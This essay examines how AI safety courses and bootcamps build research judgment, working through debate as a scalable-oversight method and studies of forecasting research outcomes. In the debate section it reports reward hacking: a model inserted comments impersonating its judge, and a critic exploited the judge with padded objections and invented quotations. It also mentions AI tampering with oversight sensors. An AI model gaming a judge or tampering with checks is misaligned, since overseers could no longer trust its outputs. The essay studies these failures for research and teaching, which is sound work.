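Before the meeting, each participant researches one approach. The facilitator pairs people who studied different ones, and one person in each pair teaches the other for seven minutes without notes. By the end, the learner should be able to describe the approach from memory, including how it would improve human feedback, why it might fail and how much it could achieve at best. The pair then swaps roles for another seven minutes. Back in the full group, two to four learners explain the approach they were just taught, and each one's teacher says whether the summary is accurate. This part takes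 about 20 minutes, including a short discussion of each approach.

Participants can't complete this exercise passively. Teachers discover gaps in their own understanding when learners ask questions, and everyone has to give at least one reason why an approach might fail. But the final check only tests whether the learner's summary matches the teacher's account. If the teacher misread the paper, the pair may pass the mistake on to the whole group unless the facilitator recognizes it.

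In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, a review of BlueDot's course, Jones (2024) reported that several participants praised the activity and that most interviewees could recall the gist of the key techniques. Jones was less confident about the effect on judgment, and thought the discussions trained critical thinking only somewhat and not very directly.

### One agenda worked through

BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* now allows 25 minutes for three core texts, one of which introduces scalable oversight, and makes the research papers on that topic optional. An earlier version of the course, outlined in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, spent 1 hour 40 minutes on scalable oversight and included the original papers on three approaches. One of these approaches, debate, is a good test of how much someone can learn by reading.

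Debate is meant to address a weakness in training models on human feedback. People reward answers that look right to them, so a model can learn to produce answers that only look right. In the introductory article on its reading list, BlueDot Impact gives the example of a simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball so that it seemed to be grasping it. With harder tasks, such as summarising a long book, people can't check every answer at the scale training requires.

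In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Developers reward the winner, so each copy learns to expose the other's false claims. If lies usually lose, training should make the model more honest, even on questions the judge could not have answered alone. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out this argument and its assumptions in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. The central assumption is that true claims are easier to defend against an opponent than false ones. Other assumptions include that training finds good debating strategies and that neither side can win with an argument too tangled for anyone to refute.

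The best evidence so far comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether to reward it. The judge's rewards rose while the share of correct answers eventually fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the model's solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic.

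In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who earned more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent in the baseline and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed a little under half of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45.

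The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak, because developers who don't have the right answers can't tell when to stop training. They also warn that on questions without a definite answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

Debate has also helped human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading an AI debate about it. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group's gain is less impressive given that it started below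 the 50 per cent expected from guessing and finished less than eight points above it. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. When the judges were given no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall may be due to chance.

The most serious objection to debate is that debaters may win by exploiting the judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories whose culprit was known. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding its case, adding jargon or using logical fallacies. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Across 369 participants, the manipulation moved verdicts towards the side using it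 by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish an effect for any single style.

Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so 8.6 points isn't the effect of average bad rhetoric. But training would filter arguments in much the same way, because it rewards whatever sways the judge. Kenton and colleagues saw this in their early runs, in which the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time. They got the method to work by limiting the length of the objections, and they think the critic would probably exploit the judge by default.

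### What the reader can and can't answer

Someone who has read this far can say that debate would deserve more work if a judge stayed reliable on questions without checkable answers, against debaters trained to exploit its weaknesses. They can also see that two more points of accuracy on mathematics problems would hardly change the case. Readers can reach these useful strategic conclusions without writing code.

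Suppose the reader joins a team running such an experiment, and the critic's win rate has been flat for a week. Both players may have stopped improving, or both may be improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues faced this problem and matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. If a later solver beats the same critic more often, the solver is still learning. A reader can understand this test in a minute, but reading about it gives no practice in noticing, unprompted, that a flat win rate is ambiguous.

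The critic's arguments raise a similar problem. In the debate runs, some critiques found steps that the solver had skipped, while others quibbled about the wording of the question. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to make up quotations. A rising win rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. Somebody on the team has to use tactical judgment to decide how many transcripts to read, what to look for, and whether to change the judge, the word limit or the instructions next. Reading about another team's decision shows only the option that team took.

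### Why comparison needs breadth

The main argument for survey courses is that someone who knows only debate, however thoroughly, can't judge whether it is more promising than the alternatives. Comparing debate with three other approaches shows how strong this argument is.

| Approach | How it should help | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposition | People check small pieces of a large task | Hard tasks split into pieces that people can judge |
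| Debate | An opponent exposes false claims to the judge | True claims are easier to defend than false ones |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels | The model learns the intended task and not the supervisor's mistakes |
| AI control | Monitoring and restrictions prevent catastrophe even if the model is working against its developers | The model can't get round the restrictions |

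This comparison helps a reader see which approaches a piece of evidence affects. Liu and colleagues' result counts directly against debate, because a debater needs to persuade the judge, but it is little help in judging whether large tasks split neatly into small ones. BlueDot's introductory article also raises a problem for all of the first three approaches. Even perfect feedback may leave a model with the wrong goals, which may show only in situations that never came up in training. Control researchers plan for models like that. A person who thinks the problem likely therefore has a reason to prefer control to all three, however well the next debate experiment goes, and would not have found that reason by working on debate alone.

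Reading broadly also exposes participants to objections to a whole agenda. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* raises the concern that such work looks mostly like capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not they are safe. The post advises extreme caution with the defence that somebody else would do the work anyway. A bootcamp participant could build a perfect debate system without having to consider this objection. The number of people already working on an agenda also matters. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that weak-to-strong generalisation has the equivalent of between two and 20 full-time researchers.

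Nanda thinks the strategic picture, meaning knowledge of which problems matter and what people have tried, is easier to learn from papers and experts than intuition is. That supports part of this argument, but he expects skill at choosing between projects to come slowly even to people who know the field well.

### Opinions that nobody checks

ARENA participants who misread an exercise usually find out because a test fails, but BlueDot participants can misjudge an agenda and finish all six units without finding out. In the voting exercise, participants voted on whether AI would transform the world within 15 years. At the end of the session, everyone wrote down a takeaway, such as an opinion they had changed, but nobody could tell them whether the new opinion was better.

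Agreement in the group is also weak evidence. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy for the biases that debaters can exploit. Juries help when the jurors make different mistakes, but if they share a bias, combining their verdicts can make the error worse. Similarly, if eight people have all just read the same introductory article, their consensus may reflect little more than how well its author explained each approach. Liu and colleagues' participants were members of the public, not aspiring researchers, but their verdicts are a reason to worry about how much style affects a newcomer's view of an agenda.

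Courses can give participants some known outcomes to test their judgment against. In another of its 2024 sessions, BlueDot gave participants seven minutes to try to make a real chatbot show a known fault, such as agreeing with whatever the user believed, and they could see whether it did. Older agendas offer slower but more relevant tests. OpenAI researchers proposed a form of task decomposition in 2018, and BlueDot's article reports that little safety research on it remained by early 2024 because many problems turned out to be hard to split into simple parts. A facilitator could give participants only the 2018 proposal and ask them what would go wrong. Redwood Research similarly asks readers of its *AI Futurism Reading List* to consider how well the predictions in older texts have held up. Such cases are limited in number, though, and an approach that stalled with the models of 2020 might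 still work with better ones.

### What published papers leave out

Even a careful reader learns from a distorted sample, because researchers are more likely to publish ideas that worked. Suppose they try 100 ideas and ten succeed. If they publish eight of the successes and nine of the 90 failures, a reader who finds every paper will see 17 results, almost half of them positive, although the true success rate is one in ten. The reader will then be too optimistic about new ideas. Learning to tell promising research from unpromising research also takes examples of both, and the reader will have seen very few bad ideas at the stage when they still seemed good.

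Kenton and colleagues are unusual in describing what failed. They tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, which sounds easier than marking one alone, but the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. Asking for solutions in numbered steps also did worse than the baseline. Critics that didn't train alongside the solver were no better than no critic. Many newcomers would have thought all three ideas worth trying, so they probably learn more about judgment from these few sentences than from the main result.

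Positive results can also look weaker when they are reanalysed. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show benefits from a simple oversight protocol, and argued that people's own biases remain a challenge for such methods. Results on debate are also mixed. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. MAIA's reading list for the week includes the best-known positive paper, which reports that debate leads to more truthful answers, but not the 2024 paper with more mixed results. The list does include an account of how tangled arguments can defeat debate, so participants who read beyond the core texts will learn about some of the method's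 problems.

Readers can also mistake an arbitrary choice for a principled one. Nanda says new researchers often assume that everything in a paper was done for a good reason. The limits on critique length in the DeepMind experiments might look like part of the theory of debate if Kenton and colleagues hadn't explained that they added them to fix a problem. A less obvious case comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, in which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge. Adding a critic helped in three. In one of these, the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones rose by 14.0 points, but by only 7.3 points when the models were given simpler instructions. Both gains were statistically significant, but about half of the larger one depended on how the researchers had worded a prompt. A newcomer may well not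 think to check for this, as anyone who has run such experiments would.

Nanda advises readers to predict a paper's methods and results before reading them, and to ask why the researchers made each choice. A discussion group could do that here by guessing how the simpler prompt would change the gain, then looking up the result. Participants would get a real answer within minutes, which few other activities in a survey course can offer. But this works only when the researchers tried the alternative and published the result. For most choices in most papers, participants would have to run the experiment themselves to find out what would have happened.

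## How quickly each kind of judgment can be tested against results

Nanda compares learning research judgment to training a neural network, because how fast people improve depends on how many outcomes they see and how much they learn from each. Feedback usually takes minutes to days for tactical decisions but can take months or years for strategic ones. Nanda therefore tells beginners not to blame themselves if their choice of problems improves more slowly than their experiments.

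### A rough count of outcomes

An illustrative count shows how large the difference is. An outcome here means a learner made a decision without knowing the answer and later found out whether it was right. Strategic decisions have two columns because a researcher learns whether a project was a good choice long before learning whether the agenda was.

For a five-week bootcamp, assume 25 days of eight hours. On the first 20 days, participants finish 12 exercises a day, half the number that would fit if every exercise took twenty minutes and nobody attended a lecture. Most exercises have one right answer, so assume that only one in six leaves something to judge, such as whether an odd plot comes from a bug. In the last week, careers talks leave three days for the capstone, with two open decisions a day. That makes

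(20 × 12) / 6 + (3 × 2) = 40 + 6 = 46

tactical outcomes. The capstone also provides one outcome about the choice of project, since participants find out whether they could answer their question in a week.

Survey course participants run no experiments. If the facilitator includes one activity with a checkable answer in each of the six units, such as guessing a published result before looking it up, participants can test their judgment six times. The course ends with a plan that nobody has carried out yet, so they have no outcomes against which to test their strategic judgment.

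We assume a research year of 46 weeks, with five eight-hour days a week and two open decisions a day that soon get an answer. Olah's estimate that testing an idea often takes months suggests about three project outcomes a year. Small projects can go faster. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers needed 103 hours on average to carry out an idea for prompting language models. Someone who spent 25 hours a week on such projects could finish 11 in a year. We also assume that nobody learns within a year whether an agenda was a good choice.

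| | Hours | Tactical outcomes | Outcomes of choosing a project | Outcomes of choosing an agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-week bootcamp | 200 | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| 30-hour survey course | 30 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Year of research | 1,840 | 460 | 3 to 11 | 0 |

On these assumptions, learners in all three rows see one tactical outcome every four or five hours. The bootcamp is much faster only if every exercise counts, in which case participants see more than one outcome an hour. The survey course's figure depends entirely on the facilitator and is zero without the guessing activity. The strategic columns are less sensitive to the assumptions. A researcher would need four to fifteen years to see 46 outcomes of choosing a project, and the last column would remain zero even if every number above were doubled.

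AI is shortening some of these feedback loops. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well people and models choose experiments. Participants only described what they wanted to try, and an AI coder wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported back. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes agents that propose ideas, run the experiments and revise the ideas without human help. The agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. A learner with such tools could see many more project outcomes in a year, at least on problems where a score is enough to tell whether an idea worked. But faster coding doesn't provide earlier evidence on whether a research agenda will help with systems that nobody has built.

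### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about intuition, since Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how it goes wrong and Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, who decide well under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough that certain signs reliably precede certain outcomes, and a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

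Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could recognize a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Over about fifteen years, one researcher found that highly educated experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would perform. Statistics from the officer school showed his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

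Tactical research decisions meet the conditions fairly well. The same mistakes recur, such as giving a model access to the word it should predict, and a test often exposes them within an hour. But the feedback isn't always clear. For example, activation patching with a badly chosen metric still produces a clean plot.

Choosing a project is harder to learn, because a failure may come from a bad idea or from poor experiments. Choosing an agenda looks more like political forecasting than nursing, because the outcome depends on how future AI systems work and what their developers decide to do. Uncertainty alone doesn't rule out skill. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment, since good players come out ahead over many hands. But a researcher may choose an agenda only a few times in a career.

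Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor known for sensing which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, when a respected researcher predicts that an agenda will do well, newcomers may join it, funders may pay for it and papers may appear. The prediction then looks right, although nobody has found out whether the work makes AI safer.

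### Whether tactical skill carries over

There is some reason to expect that practice with experiments also improves people's choice of agendas, which would make the empty columns in the table matter less. Nanda thinks the two kinds of decision draw on shared knowledge, and an agenda's theory of change often depends on steps that people can check against their experience. Someone who has seen several interpretability results prove unreliable has good grounds to doubt a plan that depends on such results.

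Kahneman and Klein, however, found that professionals are usually expert at some of their tasks and not others. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Financial analysts may judge a company's prospects well and still be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced, because the price already reflects what other investors know. Similarly, a researcher may correctly judge an interpretability experiment to be sound and still be unable to tell whether to join the research agenda behind it, because the value of joining also depends on how many people already work on the agenda and whether developers would use what they find.

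Kahneman thinks patchy expertise helps explain overconfidence. Professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term questions come to trust themselves on long-term ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A bootcamp graduate who has been right about forty plots could easily make this mistake when choosing an agenda. By contrast, the weather forecasters and engineers Klein studied usually refused to answer questions outside their competence. He suspects they learned the limits of their competence from clear feedback and personal consequences. Bootcamp participants get the clear feedback, but don't normally suffer consequences for a bad opinion about agendas.

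Two studies in 2026 tested AI models' research judgment, but only one could score it against results. Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the research problem in advance, chose tasks with quick feedback, and scored each participant on real results. They recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each of eight tasks as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same scores (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37). In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. They had no results to score those judgments against, partly because such research often concerns risks from future systems, so they measured agreement with experienced researchers. Neither test shows whether people who get better at choosing experiments also get better at choosing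 research agendas.

### How well experts predict results from a description

Choosing a project is easier to study than choosing an agenda, because somebody can eventually carry the project out. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked which method had performed better on most of the standard tests, or benchmarks. The human part of the study used 45 pairs from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, who took about nine minutes per prediction.

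The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 per cent, about the same as chance. When Wen and colleagues counted only the best-scoring expert on each topic, accuracy was still only 60.0 per cent, and even that overstates the experts' accuracy because the same 45 pairs were used to choose the best scorers. With so few pairs, a score can easily be off by 15 points in either direction, so the majority's true accuracy might be above 60 per cent too. The experts had published 18.6 papers on average, and two thirds had published on the topic they were judging. They had far more research experience than any bootcamp provides, yet they didn't reliably pick the winner.

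The experts' agreement with one another was not reassuring either. Each expert sided with the majority 75.1 per cent of the time on average, but five people tossing coins would do so about 69 per cent of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs with their outcomes and let it search older papers. It was right on 29 of the same 45 pairs and on 77 per cent of the full test set of 1,585. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent, under a harsh rule that marked an answer wrong if it changed when the two ideas were swapped. The evidence on unpublished ideas is thin, with only 33 predictions, of which 21 were correct. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result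 with a much smaller model. After training on more than 10,000 pairs, that model was right 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without such training.

Kahneman and Klein had observed the same pattern in other fields. Where the useful signs are weak, statistical methods beat people because the methods detect faint patterns and apply them consistently. The results suggest that the success of research ideas follows patterns that can be learned from thousands of examples. They also offer some support for reading courses, since these models learned from written descriptions with known outcomes and never ran an experiment. Nobody knows how many pairs a person would need to study, but at nine minutes each, 10,000 pairs would take about 1,500 hours, and a 30-hour course that did nothing else would cover 200.

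Si and colleagues tested research ideas that experts had scored on a ten-point scale in an earlier study. Researchers had written some of the ideas, and a language model had written the others. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to researchers, who had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. A second group of 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

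| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, proposed | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, proposed | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher before anyone tried them, but their scores fell much more afterward. The difference between the two groups' drops was statistically significant on every measure, though their final scores were too close to tell apart with a sample of this size.

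The human ideas' average scores seem to have held up well, but the ideas' scores relative to one another changed a good deal. Across the 19 ideas, the correlation between overall scores before and after the projects were carried out was 0.16, so the early scores explained only about 2.5 per cent of the variation in the later ones. For effectiveness the correlation was 0.02. A sample of 19 can't rule out a moderate relationship, and the later scores are still opinions, although the reviewers had seen the results. Even so, in Si and colleagues' study, experts' scores for a proposal were a very poor guide to how the finished project would rate.

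The reviewers' comments help explain why. People who read only the proposal tended to assume the method would work, and said how exciting the paper would be if it did. Reviewers of the finished work noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high running costs, almost none of which had come up before. One AI idea had impressed readers with its plan to have native speakers rate the outputs. The researcher who carried it out used an automatic judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then called that a weakness. Researchers replaced planned human evaluations in this way for six of the AI ideas, but excluding those six ideas didn't change the overall result.

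These findings matter most for survey courses, whose participants judge nearly everything from descriptions. A newcomer who ranks three well-written project proposals after an evening's reading has little reason to trust the ranking. A discussion group can at least ask the questions that the early reviewers missed, such as what the method will be compared with and what happens if the expensive part of the plan falls through. Choosing between agendas may be somewhat easier in one respect, because agendas can rest on very different assumptions that a careful reader can compare, while Wen and colleagues' pairs came from published papers, where the worst ideas had mostly dropped out already. But both studies measured only how well methods performed, not whether the problem had been worth solving.

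### Substitutes for slow feedback

Olah addresses the shortage of outcomes by using feedback that is quicker to get but less reliable. In the first exercise in *Research Taste Exercises*, the learner writes a list of research ideas, a respected mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss any ratings they still disagree on after reflection. If a mentor spends six minutes on each idea, the learner gets ten ratings in an hour. Carrying out ten ideas at the pace of the researchers in Si and colleagues' study would take more than a thousand hours.

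Another of Olah's exercises is to watch what happens when other people try ideas the learner has had. Anyone who brainstorms seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they can test, so a stranger's paper may give them the result of a test they didn't have to run. Olah admits it can hurt to see somebody else publish the idea.

To get more out of each conversation with a mentor, Nanda has the learner predict the mentor's answer and reasons before asking which of two experiments to run. If the prediction is wrong, the learner finds out what the mentor knew or noticed, then restates the mentor's reasoning until the mentor agrees with it.

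Predicting a paper's results, which Nanda also recommends, requires only the paper and some discipline, so either kind of course could include it. Mentor ratings would also work in both, but they take an expert's time. If eight survey-course participants each brought ten ideas to their facilitator, rating them would take eight hours, four times the length of the weekly meeting. Bootcamp participants can spread their questions over several weeks of lunches and guest talks. Waiting for other people to try the ideas takes longer than any course, though participants could list their ideas during the course and check the list a year later.

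Bootcamps could also use a faster version. On the Monday of capstone week, each participant would write down which of the other projects they expect to get a clear answer, then check on Friday. If 26 participants worked in pairs, everyone would see the outcomes of 12 projects besides their own. The projects would be very small, but going by the table above, participants would otherwise see only one outcome per bootcamp.

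Kahneman and Klein also recommend Klein's "premortem" for people who have already made a plan. The team imagines that its project has been a disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. This brings out doubts that people might otherwise keep to themselves, but it doesn't show which doubts are justified. Participants could run a premortem on a capstone or on the one-page plan at the end of a survey course.

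One objection to mentor exercises is that they teach the mentor's taste, including the mentor's mistakes. Olah's note includes two replies that raise similar concerns. Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher, wrote that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, and that most of his best work had begun as ideas everyone dismissed. Sergey Gorbunov, a computer scientist, advised students not to listen to established researchers at all, and noted that students could use this advice as a reason to ignore it. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but warned about survivorship bias, since people whose dismissed ideas really were bad are seldom asked for advice. Olah also suspected that many doctoral students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

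Baig and colleagues' data give some idea of how reliable one mentor's rating is. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model, and estimated how often two researchers would prefer the same proposal in a pair. Before any discussion, the estimate was 53 per cent, when chance would give about 50. After researchers discussed their disagreements, it was 68 per cent for preferences they held with strong confidence, and 77 per cent for a selected set in which the scores also differed by at least two points out of five. Some of the early disagreement was substantive, and some came from researchers misreading the proposal.

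A learner should therefore pay little attention to whether a mentor gives an idea a 6 or a 7, and much more to a 2 that the mentor still defends after a discussion. A second mentor would help too, especially one who works on a rival agenda. Even then, researchers can agree on a wrong answer, as the experts in Wen and colleagues' study often did. Predicting a paper's result avoids this problem, because the learner can check the prediction against what the experiment found.

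### Research bets that fail

One researcher argued in 2026 that people can gain some knowledge of a field only by suffering the consequences of a mistake in it, such as having a research bet fail or spending a year on something they couldn't explain to anyone. The researcher was mainly addressing people who run courses and recruit newcomers. If they have never done research, they may never notice that their advice is bad, because other people suffer the consequences. The same reasoning applies to someone choosing an agenda from a reading list, who can hold an opinion about it for years without being affected if it is wrong.

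Nanda has seen a milder version of this with the people he mentors. Many start out too attached to flawed ideas and take criticism badly, but watching some of those ideas fail usually helps. He recommends that they write down beforehand why an idea seems good, so that they can tell from the failure which reason was wrong.

Researchers don't always learn the right lesson from failure. Someone who loses a year to an agenda may blame the agenda when the experiments were poor, or blame bad luck when the agenda was hopeless. Kahneman remained confident in his assessments despite clear statistical evidence against them. A failed project also provides only one outcome and can take a year, so it makes sense to learn from other people's failures first. The reason to have at least one failure of one's own is that it makes a researcher ask, early in the next project, what would justify stopping.

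Neither kind of course normally gives participants that experience. A capstone can fail, but participants lose only a few days of work and know from the start that it will end on Friday. Survey participants write their plan in the last unit, so any failure comes after the course ends.

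## How a curriculum influences which research looks promising

Newcomers choose mostly among the research agendas a course has shown them, and they know some of those much better than others. Course designers decide whether a topic gets a week or a paragraph, often for teaching reasons.

### Why teachable topics attract more people

The clearest example is mechanistic interpretability. In 2023 O'Rourke and McDougall wrote that it had taken up "a very large fraction of total time" in ARENA's second round. Participants spent eight of the 24 taught days building transformers and studying their internals. There were good reasons for this, including quick feedback, many open problems and little need for prior knowledge or computing power. But O'Rourke and McDougall also thought interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because programmes like theirs had produced so much material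 for learning it.

Activation patching splits easily into short exercises with correct answers, so people usually write such exercises and improve them as each group of participants finds faults. Participants in the second round gave the transformers and interpretability chapter a median of 9 out of 10 for structure, compared with 6 for reinforcement learning and 5 for training large models across many processors. O'Rourke and McDougall attribute much of that gap to less user testing of the later chapters. People usually finish a well-made chapter feeling competent, and a few weeks later they tend to choose a project they know how to do. Three of the four capstones that O'Rourke and McDougall described as particularly impressive studied a model's internals. *ARENA 7.0 Call for Applicants* likewise suggests a capstone that applies the method from an interpretability exercise to other circuits.

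Some of these people go on to teach the next newcomers. ARENA based much of its 2023 interpretability chapter on Nanda's open-source material. Later, 15 researchers Nanda was mentoring used ARENA's exercises in their own training, and six rated them among their three most helpful resources. Reusing good material makes sense, but this process doesn't require anyone to compare interpretability with other research.

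A made-up example shows how quickly a difference in exercises can add up. Suppose topics A and B are equally useful, and 100 newcomers split evenly between them. A has good exercises, and 60 per cent of the people who try it stay. B has poor ones, and 20 per cent stay. That leaves 30 researchers in A and 10 in B. If the next 100 newcomers divide in the same proportions as the existing researchers, 75 try A and 45 of them stay, while 25 try B and five stay. After a third intake of 100, divided the same way, A has 125 researchers and B has about 18. The result would be the same if B were ten times as useful as A, because usefulness isn't part of the calculation.

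Teaching material can't be the whole explanation for interpretability's appeal. The announcement for a reading group on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* describes the field as "easy to teach", but also notes that researchers can publish in ordinary scientific venues and that the work appeals to people who like mathematics. It then raises the question of whether interpretability is useless. In an online debate about the field's growth, one participant argued that interpretability attracts young researchers because it also prepares them for well-paid machine-learning jobs. Another suggested that people who already enjoy machine-learning engineering look for the alignment topic most like it. O'Rourke and McDougall were giving their impression as course staff, without a similar group taught a different syllabus for comparison.

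### Wentworth's streetlight argument

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, makes a broader version of this argument in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He borrows an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because "this is where the light is". He uses "streetlighting" to mean working on what is easy to study rather than on what matters most. He thinks most AI safety researchers do it, and offers two explanations.

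One mechanism is selection. Wentworth imagines two new researchers with computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob spends a few months on debate and gets some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress and funders can see what he has produced, so he continues. How much his work improves humanity's chances is very hard to measure, so it has little effect on who stays. Repeated across a field, this process leaves mostly people like Bob, even if everyone acts sensibly. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could still be the right ones. The selection model only explains why people would work on them either way.

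Courses add earlier rounds of the same selection. A one-week capstone favours questions that give a result within the week. Participants may then apply for a research programme lasting a few months, and later for a six-month grant. Each time, it helps to have results from the previous stage. People whose problem needs two years of confused thinking have little to put in these applications. Money also affects who stays in alignment research. A participant in ARENA's second round wrote afterwards that, after several months with little or no funding, there was a good chance they would take a job making AI more capable, though they would have preferred alignment work.

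Wentworth's other explanation is psychological. Carol is also working on eliciting latent knowledge, and she notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. If the tampering is good enough, nobody can detect the problem, and any training that depends on the sensors rewards the wrong thing. She wonders whether a solution could work without trustworthy sensors, but she sees nowhere to start and within seconds turns back to something easier. Wentworth calls this "flinching away", and thinks the justification comes afterward. Carol may say that she is solving a simplified version, or that near-term AI systems will handle the hard part. Most often, he thinks, she doesn't consider the question at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

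Bootcamps could easily encourage this habit. Exercise writers give participants a starting point for every problem, so participants can spend four weeks without meeting a problem that lacks one. Survey courses can at least describe such a problem, but the discussion ends after two hours and nobody has to keep working on it. Wentworth doubts that either kind of training would help. He thinks progress on the hardest problems takes about the technical skill of a physics postdoc, and after trying to train people himself, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

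He gives no data for either model. Alice, Bob and Carol are invented, and he assumes that most alignment research is streetlighting, linking to other posts for the arguments. The models are most useful as a list of things that could go wrong when newcomers treat early progress as a sign that they have chosen well.

### Whether ease is a good reason to choose a problem

In LessWrong's annual review of older posts, one reviewer voted against the post and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", with researchers rightly preferring problems they can make progress on. The reviewer read most of the post as a complaint that other people's research taste differs from Wentworth's. A more favourable reviewer found the accounts of streetlighting and flinching insightful, but thought people with well-developed taste could do great alignment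 work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

A commenter on the post gave another reason to be careful with "hard problems". Theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, and Wentworth links to several lists that don't match. Most people's views of the core problem are therefore wrong, and someone who refuses to be distracted by easier work may spend years on something irrelevant. The commenter guessed that persisting with doomed approaches had done about as much harm as streetlighting, and pointed to leading agendas from 2018 that have made little progress since.

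Leo Gao, who says he is sympathetic to much of the complaint, answered with an example from mainstream AI. Some language researchers long dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that avoided the real problem of meaning. They were right about many of the networks' faults, but work on them still led to much more capable systems. Gao thinks most work in any field is poor and a few people do good work anyway, so a large amount of easy research doesn't show that a field has gone wrong. He considered interpretability a possible route to the hard problems. Wentworth partly agreed, replying that most interpretability research was poor too, but that with about ten times as much time as he expected, the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. He was much harsher about scalable oversight, so he didn't consider interpretability, the topic bootcamps taught most, the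 worst example of streetlighting.

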